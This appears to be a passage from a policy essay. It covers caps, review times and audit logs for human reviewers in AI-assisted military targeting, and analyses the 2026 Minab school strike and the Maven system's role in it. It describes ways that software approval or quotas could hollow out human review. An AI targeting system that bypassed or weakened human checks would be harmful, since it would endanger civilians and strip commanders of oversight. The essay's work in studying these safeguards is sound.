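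Staff may label ordinary targets as urgent to escape the longer review. The software could record how many of the "urgent" targets that the cell had not attacked were still in the same place a day later. If most were, the cell was misusing the label.

### An enemy without limits

Many practitioners who spoke to Tollast and colleagues doubted that rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were needed. They often argued that Britain's and NATO's enemies do not feel bound by such rules, so slowing one's own operations creates an unacceptable risk.

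Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. But the enemy's speed is one of the military considerations that determine what is feasible, so it can make a shorter check lawful, though a check is still required.

Limits on individual reviewers would also leave an armed force free to double its approvals by employing twice as many reviewers, if it had trained them before the war. Extra approvals may not help, because munitions run short. Where weapons are scarcer than targets, a few minutes' review is unlikely to limit how much a force can destroy, and a review that catches a decoy saves a missile.

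The objection still applies where two sides fire at each other within seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that even its five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against an opponent whose systems engage at machine speed. It replies that American air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot already leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene, and that slow or interrupted data links already delay many operations. That supports a short minimum review time in air defence, but it has little bearing on whether a headquarters can spend ten minutes reviewing a building as a target.

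### Software and junior officers

Britain's Digital Targeting Web could make a cap on human decisions easy to evade. Tollast and colleagues report that slides from an industry day in March 2026 list "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle of the defence ministry's targeting organization. Another principle is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

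Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards take time because they are extra steps. This is slightly too strong, since returning incomplete files early can save a cell work overall. But a compulsory break or a minimum review time could never satisfy the second principle. British policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which may conflict with that principle, and the programme is too new for anyone to know how the two will fit together.

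The limits should apply to attacks, so that no nomination from the cell can go forward without a review that meets them. Otherwise, if 21 reviewers each reached a cap of 72 decisions by early evening and the software could approve whatever was left, the cell would obey the cap, but nobody would be checking targets at the time of day when the workload is heaviest. If every nomination needed such a review, the 21 reviewers could send forward at most 1,512 a day, and a commander who wanted more would have to find more reviewers.

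A cap could also push decisions down to junior officers in the field, who Tollast and colleagues expect will make many of them in a large war anyway. The rule could count a captain who approves targets as a reviewer, but it would be hard to enforce because the captain is also leading troops, can sleep only when the fighting allows, and may have no connection to the software that keeps the log. A device could store the record and send it later, but a limit on hours would still have little effect. Requiring certain kinds of target, such as buildings that may hold civilians, to go back to a staffed headquarters would protect more people than a duty limit that nobody in the field could keep.

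### From cap to quota

Managers can turn a maximum into an expected output. The British slides refer to a goal of "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank. Tollast and colleagues warn that such measures risk driving out human judgement. A commander with 21 reviewers and a goal of 1,500 decisions a day would need 71.4 from each, just under a cap of 72. The cap would then be a quota in practice, and if one reviewer fell ill, the others would have to exceed it to meet the goal.

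The American cytology rules suggest that forbidding this would be weak protection on its own. Staffing the cell with 30 reviewers, at 50 decisions each, would leave spare capacity for illness and difficult cases.

The log would show whether a quota had formed. If reviewers judge cases at their own pace, their daily totals should vary with the difficulty of the cases. If most totals are 70 or 71, someone is probably treating that number as a quota. The armed force should also keep the number of approvals out of performance reports, because a reviewer who gets credit for approvals has a reason to object less often.

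### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. If reviewers worked from bad information, limits on their hours or caseload might have made no difference.

*Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials and is the source of most public information about the strike. The site was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it that way. Commercial satellite images showed that by about 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the military area. Images from the next year showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's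 play markings. According to an earlier New York Times report, targeting staff had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Those reviews took place before the war, presumably when no one was demanding 1,000 targets in a day. Giving reviewers more time per case would not help much if they look at the wrong evidence.

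The officials said haste also contributed. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time for final checks, and the Maven Smart System helped staff do in minutes work that could once take hours (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Some personnel at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not do so in this case. No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which the department had cut, reviewed the site.

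There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The tools may catch the next outdated file, but they also give reviewers more reason to assume the software has already checked the intelligence.

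A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of a war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received it. In mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times. Accounts of the Pentagon report therefore come from officials, many of them anonymous, and the final version may differ.

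None of these accounts lists fatigue as a cause. A break every 90 minutes or a shorter shift would not have corrected the database, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on the file instead of two would still have seen a Revolutionary Guard site in an old photograph. A rule about evidence would have been more useful. The software could stop any building without an image from the past few months from going forward, or search other intelligence systems for notes about the same address.

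That kind of check still takes time, because someone has to order the new image, look at it and notice the football pitch. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would have taken about 167 hours of screen time, or 28 reviewers for one shift. That is a small military burden compared with more than 150 lives, and for a fixed site on an old list, staff could have done the work before the war. Under Wolf's test, getting a fresh image was very probably a feasible precaution.

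### Bags, slides and targets

Targets differ from the cases in the best studies of limits. Armies try to deceive reviewers by hiding, moving and transmitting false signals, a problem that slide screeners don't face. Laboratories can confirm many diagnoses later, but a strike may destroy the evidence of whether a building was a lawful target. Needlessly rejecting a target can leave an enemy battery firing, a more serious result than delaying a passenger for a few minutes with a needless hand search. Targeting staff also work with analysts and lawyers, who may catch a tired reviewer's mistake or may each assume that somebody else has checked.

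For these reasons, a ministry that copied its numerical limits from baggage screening or cytology would be guessing. The underlying causes, such as lost sleep and too little time per case, apply more readily to target approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation turned to studies of drivers because there is little research on target approval itself.

An armed force could do that research in an exercise, where a wrong approval harms nobody. It could randomly assign reviewers to a cap of 72 decisions a shift or to no cap, and include seven flawed nominations among each reviewer's cases every shift. With ten reviewers, each group would review 210 flawed cases in three days. That is about enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent, if the reviewers' errors were independent.
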